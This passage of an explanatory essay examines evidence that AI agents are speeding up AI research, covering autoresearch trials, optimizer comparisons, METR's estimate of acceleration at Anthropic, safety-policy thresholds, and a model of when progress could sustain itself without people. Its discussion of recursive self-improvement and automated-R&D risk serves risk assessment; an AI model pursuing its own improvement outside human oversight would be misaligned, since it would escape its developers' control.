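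Autoresearch could try 700 changes because each test took only about five minutes. If each test had taken a day, running them one after another would have taken almost two years. Cunningham and Shetty expect agents to find it relatively hard to improve pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. They give two reasons: feedback is slow, and small tests may not predict the results of a large run.

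A failed test is also less informative than a failed proof check. When the agents in Prime Intellect's trial tested a new optimizer, they often did not readjust basic settings such as the learning rate. In the first round they rejected an optimizer called SOAP after such a test, but the final record used a version of it. GPT-5.5 also stopped some runs before the learning rate had come down, although a method that looks worse at that point may still overtake its rival.

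Experts also misjudge training methods. The slides for *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compare optimizers after careful tuning at several model sizes. Muon and similar optimizers trained small models up to 1.4 times as fast as AdamW did, but models with 1.2 billion weights only 1.1 times as fast. The paper attributes many earlier claims of larger gains to comparisons with a poorly tuned AdamW. Yet Liu and colleagues reported the same year that Muon was about twice as efficient as AdamW at larger scale, a wider disagreement than mathematicians usually have about whether a theorem applies.

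Other ideas have the opposite problem and look useless in a small test. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that the largest gains in efficiency came from innovations that help more as models grow, such as the transformer. Someone who tried such an idea on the small networks of the 1990s could have rejected it for good reasons. If AI research has an insight overhang, it may include published ideas that people tested and abandoned. A system that found one in the literature would still need to run a large experiment to show that the idea works in larger models.

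Improvements to some parts of AI development are much easier to check than others. You can compare a new program for multiplying matrices with the old one in seconds. In 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve made one such program 23% faster, which reduced the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%. Agents may use up the stock of unused results about this kind of software long before they can do the same for new training methods.

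### Gains that companies keep to themselves

The public records may miss most of what AI has contributed. A company that discovers a cheaper way to train models has good reason not to tell its competitors. Anthropic also limited how much Claude Fable 5 would help users develop advanced language models, so outsiders in a public competition may not have had the same help as the company's staff.

From August to October 2026, staff at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that, since October 2025, Anthropic's models had been improving on well-specified tasks 1.9 times as fast as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

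The figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable analyses of the data, and falls to 1.4 when models from other developers are included. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but thought other factors had mattered more in late 2025. If these shares simply add up, Anthropic would now be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before even without AI's help.

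This is much stronger evidence that AI is speeding up AI development than anything in the public series. It is weak evidence of an insight overhang, though, because AI can speed up research without using old ideas. An agent that writes code, finds bugs and runs experiments overnight lets researchers test more of their own ideas. To separate these effects, someone would have to list the improvements and trace each one to its source. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying it could help other developers.

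Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a company meets it when it observes or expects progress that is plausibly due to AI and twice as fast as the fastest sustained progress before AI contributed much. She thought Anthropic had already crossed it. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), judged it plausible that the company's models had crossed an early-warning threshold by July, but agreed that their catastrophic risk was low. In a securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models.

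### When progress would sustain itself

Cunningham and Shetty extend their apple-picking model to a robot that grows taller by eating the apples. Each generation of AI agents makes all the improvements within its reach, and the next generation's reach depends on how many improvements people and agents have made so far. Progress sustains itself without people if each generation's gain brings enough new results within reach to give the next generation a larger gain.

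Suppose a new agent's reach is ten percentage points greater than its predecessor's. If the additional improvements it finds raise the next agent's reach by 12 points, and each later gain is also 1.2 times the one before, the next two gains are 14.4 and 17.3 points, and agents soon reach everything. If the second gain is only eight points, and each later gain is 0.8 times the one before, the gains never total more than 50 points, including the first ten.

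In reality, the ratio would vary with how many unused improvements are just beyond the current agent's reach and how much each one helps. A large insight overhang could push the ratio above 1 for a few generations, but it would fall again once agents had used up the dense part of the stock. The model also leaves out the need for computing power to run experiments, which could slow progress even if many improvements were within reach.

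The public experiments can't establish whether the ratio is above 1. Karpathy's agent improved a much smaller model, not itself, and nobody measured whether the 11% gain helped build a better agent. Prime Intellect's agents failed to produce new ideas, which suggests that they could not have kept going without people, but developers have released much stronger models since May.

METR's estimate is more relevant because it concerns the models that Anthropic uses in its own research. But people still do that research too, and a yearly average doesn't show whether the pace is still rising. A single jump to a faster steady pace could produce the same average as a pace that rises with every model. Mowshowitz (2026) emphasises in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Cotra calculates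 that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, but only if the acceleration compounds. To find out whether it does, researchers would have to compare how much each of several successive models contributed to the next, allowing for changes in staff and computing power.
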